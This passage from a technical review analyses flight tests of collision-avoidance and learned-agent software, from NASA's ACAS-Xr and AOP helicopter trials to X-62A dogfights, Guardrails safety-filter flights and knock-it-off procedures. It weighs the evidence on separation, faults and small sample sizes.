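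Because the routes were scripted, agreement with the simulator is also weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. Baccheschi and colleagues say that, with a few exceptions, the test points went as the simulations had predicted. But the middleware flew the same routes against the same single intruder in simulation and in flight, so the flights mostly checked the simulator on cases it had already run.

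### Collision avoidance results

Baccheschi and colleagues count all 33 planned collision avoidance points as flown. Rorie and Smith, who ran this part of the research, dropped one low-speed run because the ownship had flown its route incorrectly, which leaves 32. They give these average distances at the closest point of approach:

| ACAS-Xr setting | Ownship speed | Points planned | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
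|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 90 knots | 8 | 0.5 NM | 438 ft |
| Collision avoidance | 20 knots | 4 | 1.1 NM | 222 ft |
| Detect-and-avoid, en-route | 90 knots | 7 | 1.8 NM | 389 ft |
| Detect-and-avoid, en-route | 20 knots | 4 | 1.3 NM | 377 ft |
| Detect-and-avoid, terminal | 90 knots | 5 | 0.09 NM | 567 ft |
| Detect-and-avoid, structured | 90 knots | 5 | 0.09 NM | 671 ft |

No run ended in a near mid-air collision. In the detect-and-avoid runs, an intruder entered the ownship's protected zone once, through pilot error. The intruder was overtaking the slow-moving ownship, and the pilot mistakenly climbed toward the intruder's altitude before correcting to a descent. In another low-speed run, the pilot was so busy setting up the encounter that he missed the spoken caution and waited for the resolution advisory.

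The pilots followed every resolution advisory. In an earlier simulator study, pilots had failed to comply with up to 40 per cent of advisories, most often because they were close to the ground. The test flights stayed above 1,500 feet, so the pilots did not have that reason to disregard an advisory. Rorie and Smith add that the formality of a flight test, and having the intruder in sight, may have made the pilots more willing to let the software continue.

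The pilots thought the advisories were wrong in three of the runs. In one, the intruder was crossing at the same height. ACAS-Xr commanded a climb, added a right turn and quickly dropped the climb. The turn continued for another 30 seconds and changed the ownship's track by 122 degrees in all, in the same direction the intruder was flying. In the other two, ACAS-Xr commanded a climb, switched to level flight after a few seconds, then commanded another climb several seconds later. The pilots said the helicopters hadn't gained enough separation to justify levelling off.

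### The run that ended with a knock-it-off

Two test points ended in a knock-it-off. One, early in the final phase, was stopped because the Black Hawk's transponder had the wrong settings. The other was the disputed run described earlier, in which ACAS-Xr had already begun its manoeuvre.

Rorie and Smith describe a run in which the helicopters approached head-on, with the intruder in the "structured" class and descending toward the ownship's height. ACAS-Xr commanded a descent, and the ownship descended. ACAS-Xr then commanded level flight while the intruder was still descending, and the test conductor ended the run.

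Baccheschi and colleagues said the collision avoidance team was still reviewing whether the manoeuvre would have given the expected separation. Rorie and Smith, who belong to that team, don't answer this in their paper, but they report that no terminal or structured run broke the class's own protected zone, because the helicopters never came within 450 feet of each other vertically. That would satisfy the mission rules' 250-foot limit. But a knock-it-off starts a separation manoeuvre that takes the intruder to at least 500 feet above or below the ownship. If the 450-foot figure includes this run, the separation may be due as much to the crews as to the software.

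The structured class left very little time because its advisories came when the helicopters were about a nautical mile apart. Two helicopters flying head-on at 90 knots each close that distance in 20 seconds. After 15 seconds they are a quarter of a nautical mile apart, where the mission rules begin to apply. In that time, the ownship can descend at most 125 feet at 500 feet per minute, the rate the middleware used. If the intruder is descending just as fast, this only keeps the vertical gap steady, and if the ownship levels off, the gap shrinks by about 8 feet per second.

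A pilot who responds manually has even less time, because manual responses in the terminal and structured runs took 6 or 7 seconds on average. In 7 seconds, the two helicopters would close by a third of a mile.

If the intruder had been in the en-route class, the pilot would have received a caution before any resolution advisory. Pilots at cruising speed always acted on the caution early enough to avoid an advisory. Even an advisory 35 seconds before the closest point of approach would leave time to descend about 290 feet. In the structured class, the pilot received only the advisory, which is mainly meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, not to keep the separation the mission rules require.

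ACAS-Xr may therefore have worked as designed, with settings less strict than the mission rules, or it may have levelled off too soon. Two runs in which pilots objected to the same kind of command give the second explanation some support, because they didn't use the structured class. In those runs, the software returned to a climb within seconds. The knock-it-off ended this run before anyone could see whether ACAS-Xr would command another descent. The late alert may have turned a brief level-off into a breach of the rules. Engineers could test this by replaying the recorded positions in a simulator and letting the run continue.

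The run is at most an example of software that enforces a smaller minimum distance than the test procedure requires. ACAS-Xr was tracking the intruder throughout, so the run doesn't show how a planner behaves near an aircraft it has no data on.

### Tests near real airports

NASA tested the terminal class over open water, where the ownship descended to imitate an approach or climbed to imitate a departure. The pilots found it hard to judge whether the alerts would suit a real airport, and Rorie and Smith list a real terminal area among the conditions that still need testing.

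Reliable Robotics flew its 2026 tests near airports. According to AIN, the company reported that ACAS X behaved differently there than en route. In NASA's flights, the average horizontal distance at cruising speed fell from 1.8 nautical miles in the en-route class to 0.09 in the terminal class, which suggests how large such a difference could be. Part of the drop occurred because the terminal class banned commanded turns, so the helicopters had to separate by height. The two sets of flights differ too much to use one to check the distances in the other.

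For a test team, the change between classes may matter more than the behaviour in either one. The terminal area extends 4 to 5 nautical miles from the runway and 2,000 feet above it. A test aircraft that takes off with a chase aircraft beside it will usually cross that boundary on the way out and again on the way back. If the software assigns the classes automatically, the protected distance around the chase aircraft could increase from 1,500 to 4,000 feet. A crew that saw no alerts on departure could then get one during the first test point.

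### Path-planning results

The planner's 51 test points fell into eight groups. In the first, the pilot looked at AOP's suggested routes without accepting any, so the team could watch how AOP detected conflicts as the helicopters approached each other. In the second, the pilot accepted one of the first routes offered. Two groups changed the ownship's arrival time, one with a conflict to resolve and one without. The other four covered different planning horizons, an intruder that suddenly changed its plan, flight in corridors, and denser virtual traffic.

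The crews completed 34 of the 51 points, but this isn't a success rate, because time ran out before they could fly them all. Some attempts did fail, including three at planner cards that the flight log for 25 October lists without a cause.

Outside corridors, the AOP planner met or exceeded all of Barrows and colleagues' success criteria, and they found it reliable at detecting and resolving conflicts, avoiding new ones and meeting arrival times.

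These results apply to traffic that makes its intended route known, as the Black Hawk and all the virtual aircraft did. The virtual aircraft followed stored routes from a database on board the ownship, so the flights tested whether AOP could find a way through heavy traffic but not how other pilots would react to the route it chose.

Runs in corridors were less successful. The team created each corridor by surrounding the ownship with virtual restricted airspace, which AOP always avoids. In some runs the two helicopters merged into the same stream, in others they met head-on, and in others the ownship had to delay its arrival after leaving the corridor. Barrows and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to the tighter space and the narrower choice of manoeuvres. They conclude that dense traffic in corridors needs its own method of managing routes, with new software to support it.

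The corridor results are a practical example of conflicting constraints, the same problem that can leave a barrier filter with no acceptable command. Such conflicts also limit the most obvious fix for a missing rule, which is to add it to the planner's constraints. If a team adds constraints for a chase aircraft, a formation partner and a reserved block of airspace, the planner may no longer find any route.

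Pilots also needed time to consider what AOP suggested. They normally had 20 seconds to select and accept a route. When the team cut this to 15 seconds, the pilots' average workload rating rose from 4.4 to at least 6. With 40 seconds, it fell to about 4. A pilot who checks a suggested turn against a briefed rule uses some of that time.

### Faults that appeared in flight

Baccheschi and colleagues say that several problems not seen in simulation appeared during the June flights and together sharply reduced the number of runs the crews could complete. Two more faults appeared in the October flights.

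| Problem | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data up to 10 seconds late | A badly worded manual for the receiver led programmers to write code that fell behind | AOP and the middleware worked from old positions |
| Set-ups that the helicopters couldn't fly | A waiting orbit was too close to the start point | Crews had to restart runs |
| Lost messages between the helicopters | The data link dropped out, and the software didn't repeat its messages | The two copies of the middleware failed to coordinate |
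| False signs of good health on the displays | The software didn't check its connections properly | Crews began runs with a faulty system |
| A helicopter lower than the software assumed | The software didn't allow for an error in the helicopter's altitude data | The first automated approach didn't level off at the planned 30 feet |
| A turn that went on too long | The middleware failed to stop when ACAS-Xr withdrew the turn command | The pilot noticed and reported it |

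The late traffic data is the most relevant of these to a planner. Baccheschi and colleagues mention delays of up to 10 seconds in their account of the June flights, but in their list of lessons they report the longer lags and dropouts described earlier. They trace the lags mainly to the code, which they later corrected.

The receiver was sold for use on the ground. The team chose it because its data was easy to read into the middleware, and never verified it against the detailed standards for airborne receivers, including the one for delay. The project's own requirement, which the team marked as passed, was that the receiver pick up traffic on either of two radio frequencies. This requirement set no limit on delay, so a receiver that delivered every report ten seconds late would also have met it.

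For the planner runs, the team stopped relying on the broadcasts. Instead, the Black Hawk sent its navigation data to the ground station, which relayed it to the ownship. That solved the problem for the test, but a relay has its own delays, and Baccheschi and colleagues point out that such a feed may not exist in ordinary service.

Accounts of the automated approach leave unclear how the campaign counted interventions. Baccheschi and colleagues say that the error was easy to correct during the manoeuvre because the pilot could quickly return to manual control, which suggests a pilot did take over. Yet Baccheschi told Aerospace America that no software breakdown had required a pilot to intervene. Both statements can be true if the team counted the error as a wrong setting rather than a software breakdown, or if she was speaking only of the avoidance software. Readers who use the number of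 interventions to judge a system's safety need to know what the team left out of the count.

### Scripted encounters and trained crews

The ownship's pilots trained in a classroom and a simulator, then practiced representative test points in the helicopter itself while it was parked on the ground in front of a large screen. They knew from the test cards what to expect. In the air, one crew usually saw the other helicopter when it was still 4 to 10 nautical miles away. The pilots' reactions are therefore weak evidence of how pilots would react if a turn surprised them and they first had to find the other aircraft. The pilots themselves warned that performance in ordinary operations would probably be worse.

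Only two NASA pilots flew the ownship's collision avoidance runs, and one flew twice as many as the other. Some averages are based on only a few responses. For example, the two-second average reaction time to advisories at cruising speed comes from two runs. Rorie and Smith therefore describe their data without drawing statistical conclusions from it.

The intruder was equally predictable. It broadcast its position and did not try to avoid the ownship. In the collision avoidance runs at cruising speed, it approached from ahead, from the side or from behind, and both aircraft usually flew straight until the software reacted. The campaign didn't include aircraft that broadcast nothing, flight close to the ground, or more than one live intruder. One pilot said he would want to see the software handle several real aircraft before using it in busier airspace.

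Scripted encounters also favor situations that require the software to respond. The team designed the routes to trigger an alert, so it learned how ACAS-Xr and AOP respond to a conflict they can detect. Encounters designed this way are unlikely to include a long, uneventful flight beside another aircraft with a waypoint on the far side of that aircraft. In that case, nothing would trigger an alert until the planner turned.

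### The missing case

Neither Baccheschi and colleagues nor Rorie and Smith report a turn toward a neighbouring aircraft that the software had not been set to avoid. The side-by-side turn analysed earlier is therefore a constructed example. It follows from how a planner computes its route, but these flights don't show how often it happens.

The software was tracking the intruder in all of the campaign's closest events, so none of them came from a missing entry in a list of aircraft. Because of a bug, the middleware continued a turn after ACAS-Xr had withdrawn the command. ACAS-Xr itself commanded the 122-degree turn, which the pilots thought inappropriate. The climb toward the intruder was a pilot's mistake.

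The campaign was unlikely to produce the missing case because the intruder was included in AOP's data by design. Private aircraft often flew through the test area, and AOP had no data on them. But the crews and a ground radar station tracked them, and the team never had to end a run because of them. AOP may have chosen routes toward some of these aircraft without anyone noticing, since a turn toward an aircraft five miles away would have looked harmless.

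A test team could produce the case deliberately at low risk. The neighbouring aircraft would fly alongside the test aircraft, 1,000 feet higher. The engineers would leave it out of the planner's data and put the next waypoint on the side where it was flying. If the planner turned the test aircraft that way, the two would still be 1,000 feet apart in height, as long as the team also prevented the test aircraft from climbing. Repeating the run with the neighbouring aircraft in the data would show whether including it was enough to stop the turn.

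## Flight tests of learned agents and safety filters on a modified F-16

A learned controller has no list of settings for engineers to read, so its behaviour in flight matters more as evidence than it does for the avoidance software on NASA's helicopters. Much of the public evidence from fighter-sized aircraft comes from one jet, the X-62A. Learned controllers have flown it since December 2022, and against another crewed jet since September 2023.

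### The X-62A and its safety layers

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It is also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) because engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. An upgrade in 2022 gave it enough computing power to be flown by machine-learning software, which test programmes call an AI agent. The agents here are mainly learned controllers, though some developers combine reinforcement learning with other methods.

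An agent on the X-62A controls the aircraft through Lockheed Martin's interface software, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, which sends it the aircraft's state and converts its commands into a form the flight controls can use. In the setup Singletary and colleagues describe, the experimental software commands a roll rate and a load factor (how many g the jet should pull), and lower layers calculate how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The learned controller that Molnar and colleagues simulated on the same aircraft could also set the throttle.

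For the dogfighting tests, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built another program to connect the agents to the jet, so that several companies' agents could fly on one aircraft. The program also contained simulated weapons and the air combat training rules, which human pilots follow for safety when they practise against each other.

An older system of "safety trips" sits underneath all this. The Air Current reports that it dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the software at any time. Calspan, which supplies the jet's simulation system, says the upgrade did not change the safety systems.

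Keeping the old system was sensible because its reliability doesn't depend on the agent. But it protects the aircraft only from its own motion. In their detailed simulation of the jet, Molnar and colleagues monitored limits that included angle of attack, sideslip, g-load, roll and yaw rates, speed, and control surface movement. A smooth turn toward another jet can stay well within all of these limits.

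Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that all these flight tests were "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. That is a demanding standard for unproven software, but normal F-16 flying includes dogfight practice. The school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" and cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

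Disconnecting the agent may also not be enough near another aircraft. Suppose two jets fly side by side at 600 miles per hour, 2,000 feet apart, and the agent begins a level 4-g turn toward the other jet. Ignoring the time needed to roll, the gap shrinks to about 1,450 feet after three seconds. If the safety pilot disconnects the agent at that moment and flies straight, the jets are still converging at about 360 feet per second. They come within 1,000 feet just over a second later and pass about 380 feet apart. The pilot has to turn away quickly. Gray said that after a safety trip, things still look bad at first and then slowly get better, which is fine at altitude in empty sky but less so near another aircraft.

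### From simulation to the first flights

The dogfighting agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019 to develop autonomy that fighter pilots would trust. In August 2020 its agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights.

The Washington Times (2024) reports that the developers of that agent had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE, told reporters that the simulations at first did not require agents "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The developers added that requirement before live flights began. An agent trained without such rules can win by flying in ways that no test team would allow, so the five-nil score is weak evidence of how well this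 one would have done under them.

The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights, shared between ACE and one of the laboratory's own programmes, which practised longer-range combat. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software within minutes. Lockheed Martin reports that an agent flew the aircraft for a total of more than 17 hours.

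All the opponents in December were computer-generated. This was a sensible way to start, because an agent that flew too close to its opponent would break a rule without endangering anyone, and engineers could find the violation in the recorded data. The laboratory said the agents kept within real airspace boundaries while manoeuvring, but gave no distances.

In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron said the team had no major problems but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he didn't specify. He also said that using the X-62A had let the programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. NASA's decision to rely on ground tests for ACAS-Xr also saved time by removing a step from the build-up. For the X-62A, the safety trips and the safety pilot made up for much of that loss.

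### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. The crews started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and finally had the jets approach each other nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

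The 1,200 miles per hour is presumably the combined speed of two jets approaching each other at about 600 each. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the jet flew at Mach 2, which is probably a garbled version of the same figure. At that closing speed, jets a nautical mile apart would meet in about three and a half seconds. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away would have almost no time left, so the crews must have relied on setting up each pass with enough room.

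The number of dogfights is hard to establish. Kohler says the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, a count that apparently includes the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the 21 flights came before the dogfights. Neither account gives the number of flights or engagements against the crewed F-16, which readers would need to judge how well the agents kept their distance from a real aircraft.

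The software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the team often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or airborne. Three companies and the Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents, and the crews switched between them. The flights therefore tested a series of related programs, and a safe flight by one version is only indirect evidence that the next is safe.

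The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with making such fast changes possible. This is convincing for the jet's own limits, because the trips work the same way whichever agent is flying. It is less convincing for separation, because a changed agent could pass closer to an opponent without bringing the jet near any of those limits. The rules that protected the other F-16 had to come from the agents' training, the connecting software and the pilots.

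The agents did have data on the other jet, which they needed to fight it. Search, the test pilot who built the tunnel environment described earlier, noted in 2025 that the X-62A had not yet used real-world sensors or flown against uncooperative opponents, so the opponent's position presumably reached the agents over a data link. As in NASA's campaign, the second aircraft was part of the experiment and cooperated with it. The dogfights therefore provide little evidence about how the agents would handle a chase aircraft that nobody had entered in the data.

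Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that on 2 May 2024 an agent flew the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. The Air Force was confident enough in the arrangement to put him on board, but a demonstration flight adds almost nothing to the test data.

### Training rules and closing speed

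The Debrief quotes Valpiani as saying there were "no violations of the training rules" in the 2023 campaign. A DARPA video made a similar claim, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). If this is right, it is encouraging. The training rules are a test procedure in the sense used here, and ACE wrote at least some of them into software instead of leaving them to the crew.

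Two of the criteria for ending a run are public. *Autonomy for the World* (2025), by an engineer at Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, says crews would call a knock-it-off if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Officials announced a closest distance of 2,000 feet, which is consistent with the 1,000-foot limit.

But outsiders can't check the claim of no violations, because the officials didn't publish the full list of rules, the separation recorded in each engagement or the method of counting violations. Shield AI describes "near-zero" safety violations as a top priority, which is a goal rather than a result and is slightly weaker than Valpiani's claim of none.

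The reports about interventions are similarly incomplete because they don't give the number of safety trips. Kohler says the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they never had to take control away from the agent. But a safety trip disengages the agent automatically, so both statements could be true even if some trips occurred.

Shield AI reports that in early test flights, pilots found that its agent closed too aggressively on its opponent when lining up a gunshot. Human pilots use a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to how far away the opponent is. The engineers added this rule to the agent's training, and the company says that precision and safety improved at once in later tests.

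This looks like a case of a missing rule in a learned controller. The company's criteria for live flight included winning more than 90 per cent of simulated fights that began with an advantage, and closing fast can help with that, so the agent may have behaved this way without any malfunction. The developers had given it goals and a minimum distance but not a habit that the pilots took for granted, and the pilots noticed because they were in the jet.

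The pilots' rule has roughly the same form as the barrier condition described earlier, although Shield AI published no numbers for it. The company used the rule in training, which influences the agent's behavior but doesn't check every command as a filter would. In the wingman study by Hobbs and colleagues, the closing-speed rule was also outside the filter.

A more accurate simulation of the jet might not have prevented this, although Shield AI presents the episode as a lesson about differences between simulation and flight. If the training didn't penalise fast closure, the agent would have learned the same approach even if the simulated aerodynamics had been perfect.

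### Guardrails: pushing against the limits

In ACE, officials announced that agents had kept the rules. For Guardrails, the filter described earlier that blends incoming commands with a backup manoeuvre, the recorded test data are public. Singletary and colleagues flew it on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026.

A human pilot gave the commands in all of these tests. The crews flew 14 test points in five flights, and in many of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

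| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The filter capped the command at 4 g; the measured load briefly went slightly over |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed up against the ceiling, then down against the floor | The jet stayed between them but bounced gently near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled toward it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
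| Geofence and altitude floor | Descended toward both at once | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test over 10 minutes | The jet kept clear of the fence and floor, with small overshoots in load |

The paper sorts the constraints into three classes: g-load, altitude and the jet's position relative to a fence. The equations for all three use only the jet's own state, and none concerns another aircraft. These flights are good evidence that a filter can enforce a written limit on a real fighter, but they provide no evidence about separation from a neighbouring aircraft.

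Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate on the test points, despite the small overshoots in load. The overshoots were harmless here, but they mean that "success" allowed small violations. A team that set a separation limit with no margin would have to decide beforehand whether 980 feet counts as success when the limit is 1,000.

In some of the tests, the jet also lost speed rapidly, which none of the filter's limits covered. The paper suggests adding limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent this. Guardrails couldn't predict the loss of speed because its model of the aircraft left out the equation for airspeed. The designers had omitted it because the filter didn't control speed. A jet could therefore stay within the fence, the floor and the g-limit while slowing down too much. The safety trips and the pilot remained as backups.

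The aircraft bounced near the altitude limits because, when the pilot kept pushing, control shifted rapidly between the pilot's command and the backup manoeuvre. A stronger filter would have reduced the motion, but the designers knowingly accepted it so that the pilot would keep some control right up to the limit. In the test of altitude limits alone, the filter never took over completely. It also began to intervene further from the floor than its designers thought necessary.

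In theory, nearly all of this carries over to a learned agent. The proof applies to any reasonably well-behaved stream of commands, whether from a person or a neural network, and a pilot who tries hard to break the limits is a tougher test than an agent that just doesn't take them into account.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to a learned agent. First, an agent may change its commands much faster than a person can move a stick, and Guardrails relies on a simplified model of how quickly the jet responds, which caused the overshoots. Second, the bouncing depended partly on how the pilot reacted to the filter, and an agent trained without the filter might react differently. Flying the same 14 test points with an agent in command would resolve much of this uncertainty, and the X-62A already has the interface for it.

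### The campaigns of 2026

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have since given agents direct control of the X-62A in more kinds of test. In a project called HAVE REMY, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, an agent flew manoeuvres to evade a missile. The company reported more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist. Test pilot students also gave feedback on new monitoring software that compares an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Such comparisons would measure the differences that Hefron mentioned in 2023, but the announcement doesn't include any.

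HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, is more relevant to separation because it used a second aircraft. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts of a T-38 jet trainer in eight flights. The agent found the T-38 with an infrared sensor in a pod on the X-62A, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data.

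This is a real advance on the dogfights, but it also creates new ways for the data to omit an aircraft. A passive infrared sensor detects heat and emits no signal, so it can't measure distance by timing an echo and has to estimate it by other means. An error in that estimate directly affects any rule about minimum separation. If the pod supplies only a track of the target, the agent has no information about a chase aircraft off its wing.

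Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful and says the team integrated and ground-tested the agents in three months. It doesn't define success or say how many intercepts the crews attempted. Neither the company nor the Air Force gives the distances between the jets or the rules that kept them apart. Some of these details may be secret, since the company says the sensor data was classified.

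The other April campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, was the most relevant to safe bounds. Kohler says in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that it tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within operational limits set by their users. The campaign also put another company's agent on the jet and added new computer chips for processing sensor data. A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates one HAVE HOLIDAYS mission to 29 April.

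The Air Force has announced that the test took place, but its account includes no results for the rules. It leaves out which limits the users set, whether any concerned another aircraft, how many flights the crews made and how often the rules intervened. DefenseScoop's report doesn't include these details either. If the rules enforce only what a user enters, the user must still remember to account for every aircraft.

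### How much a few flights can support

Even if every trial in these campaigns had gone well, the numbers would leave room for a fairly high failure rate. The calculation used earlier for NASA's 67 runs gives these upper limits, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Campaign | Published count | Failure rate still possible if all succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution | 21 flights | 13 per cent |
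| Guardrails | 14 test points | 19 per cent |
| HAVE REMY | Over 100 test points | 3 per cent |
| HAVE HEAT | 27 intercepts | 11 per cent |
| HAVE HOLIDAYS | None | No basis for a figure |

These limits favour the programmes because they assume independent trials of one unchanging system. But the ACE software changed between flights, and a Guardrails flight could include several test points with the same jet in the same weather. The figures also can't be added together because each campaign tested something different.

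The number of flights understates the value of Guardrails, however. Its paper shows second by second what the pilot asked for, what the filter commanded and how the jet responded, so a reader can see the margins shrink and recover. An engineer can learn more about why the filter worked from one such recording than from a hundred test points that a press release calls successful. The recordings also made the overshoots and the bouncing public.

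Almost all of the information comes from people with a stake in the results. DARPA and the Air Force funded and described the work, and Lockheed Martin and Shield AI sell autonomy software. The lead author of the Guardrails paper runs 3Laws, which turns this kind of research into products, and an Air Force research programme funded the study. This is normal for flight testing and doesn't make the claims false, but the public is more likely to hear about 27 intercepts than about the attempts that didn't count.

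Some of the gaps exist because officials withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds. A win rate could be useful to an adversary. The smallest separation in each engagement and the number of safety trips would probably reveal much less about tactics, and outsiders could learn far more about safety from them than from the win rate.

The flights do support a narrower claim, that a test team can fly learned agents near another jet without an accident if it has independent safety trips, cooperative opponents, encoded training rules and a pilot on board. Officials did not claim to have certified the agents. Valpiani told Breaking Defense that there is not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

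The X-62A flies with a pilot on board, but the Air Force plans to field uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed ones, under a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the X-62A tests are meant to inform. An agent has already flown an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* credits that flight with proving a "multi-layer safety framework". Nobody on board such an aircraft can notice that it is closing too fast on a nearby jet, so the software, people on the ground or the other jet's pilot must notice instead.

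## Procedures that cover what the planner does not

The crews of NASA's two helicopters and the ground station staff had to notice when a run was going wrong. The mission rules specified what to watch for and when to stop. Baccheschi and colleagues publish the final rules in full and explain some of their reasoning, so outsiders can work out how the rules would perform in a case the team never flew.

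### The mission rules

Engineers first protected the helicopters by drawing routes that would keep them apart even if nobody did anything. In planner runs, the helicopters flew at the same height, and the routes had to keep them at least 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 feet) apart. Collision avoidance runs required 0.2 nautical miles at the same height, or 0.1 nautical miles with 150 feet of vertical separation. Runs in ACAS-Xr's terminal and structured classes required 0.25 nautical miles and 250 feet of vertical separation.

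As the helicopters closed, the rules required more of the people. The times below assume a head-on run at 100 knots each, with a planned miss of 0.1 miles:

| Distance apart | Time to closest point | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 NM | 18 s | The ground station calls out the distance |
| 0.75 NM | 13 s | A pilot with access to the controls has the other helicopter in sight; otherwise the run ends, unless at least 500 feet of height separate them |
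| 0.25 NM | 4 s | The run ends if the height difference is under 500 feet, unless the avoiding manoeuvre has started and the helicopters are moving apart; under 250 feet it ends regardless |

The planned miss distance is smaller than the limit for ending a run because it is a backup to that limit. The limit is there to stop a run in which the software has done too little, and the planned miss protects the crews if they are also too slow.

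Two other rules covered unexpected behaviour. Each test card stated what the team expected the software to do, and any anomalous behaviour ended the run, however far apart the aircraft were. The ownship's crew also radioed each change of path to the intruder's crew and the ground station as the software generated it.

For a missing constraint, these two rules are more useful than the distance limits. If the card for a side-by-side leg says "no turns to the right", the first few degrees of right bank are anomalous, and the crew can stop the run without knowing whether a bug or a setting caused the turn. With AOP, the warning could come even earlier. Each new route began by matching the old one, so a radio call when the pilot accepted it would normally give the other crew about 20 seconds' notice. But a turn at a waypoint already in the route needs no acceptance, and nothing prompts the pilot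 to check it.

The team also used several sources to track the distance between aircraft. The main safety display in the ground station used navigation data that bypassed NASA's software, because that software was under test. The safety pilots had tablets with their own receivers for position broadcasts, and a Sikorsky ground radar provided another check. If the sources disagreed, the crews gave priority to whichever showed the least separation. The hazard analysis rated a mid-air collision with the intruder as catastrophic but improbable.

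### The knock-it-off, step by step

The crews flew the knock-it-off by hand, and they reviewed it before each encounter:

1. Both helicopters stop following their programmed paths. The S-76B reverts to its mechanical controls and the Black Hawk to its own flight augmentation system.
2. The ownship's crew rolls level, stops any climb or descent and holds that condition. The crew calls out the ownship's GPS altitude and heading by radio.
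3. The intruder's crew increases the height difference, descending to at least 500 feet below the ownship if it is already lower, or climbing to at least 500 feet above if it is higher.
4. The intruder turns away, to a heading at least 90 degrees from the ownship's.

The crews have different jobs because they start in different situations. The ownship may be halfway through a manoeuvre the software commanded, so its crew first has to recover from whatever attitude that left them in. The intruder's crew has been following a simple route and has more attention to spare. A steady ownship is also easier to avoid than one that is still manoeuvring.

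The intruder's crew can start turning and climbing without waiting for the radio call, because they should already know roughly where the ownship is and whether it is above or below them. They then use the call to decide when to stop. If they have lost sight of the ownship, the crew that can still see the other aircraft directs them by radio or manoeuvres in their place. Baccheschi and colleagues compare the procedure to how military formations train for losing sight of each other, and say crews are more likely to fly one simple procedure correctly.

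The published steps don't specify which way the intruder should go if both helicopters are at the same height, as they were in every planner run. The test cards included the knock-it-off procedure for each encounter and may have given the direction.

### The rules applied to the side-by-side turn

In the side-by-side turn, the aircraft come within a quarter of a mile of each other just after 20 seconds and reach their closest point about four seconds later. At the quarter-mile limit, the ownship has turned 60 degrees and is flying toward the neighbour's track. If somebody calls a knock-it-off at that moment, the ownship's crew rolls level instantly and the neighbour flies straight on, the two pass about 1,225 feet apart. They would have passed 1,275 feet apart if the ownship had kept turning.

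Levelling off therefore doesn't help, and the neighbouring aircraft's turn helps little. Even if its crew began turning away at 3 degrees per second at the same instant, the two aircraft would still pass about 1,280 feet apart.

The heading rule then creates a new problem. The ownship is on the neighbour's left, so the neighbour must turn right to turn away. Reaching a heading 90 degrees from the ownship's in that direction requires a 150-degree turn, which takes 50 seconds and carries the neighbour back across the ownship's path. If both crews followed the steps literally, the aircraft would pass within about 400 feet of each other horizontally, some 40 seconds after the call. To complete its 500-foot height change by then, the neighbour would need to climb or descend at about 750 feet per minute. A left turn of only 30 degrees also satisfies the heading rule, but it begins as a turn toward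 the ownship. It would bring the aircraft slightly closer for a few seconds, to about 1,150 feet, after which they would keep moving apart.

Crews who could see each other would presumably not fly the steps so literally. Also, NASA wrote the steps for helicopters that met on planned conflict routes, so a team that wants to fly abreast should work out its own knock-it-off procedure. The ownship could, for example, turn back the way it came while the neighbour holds its heading and changes height.

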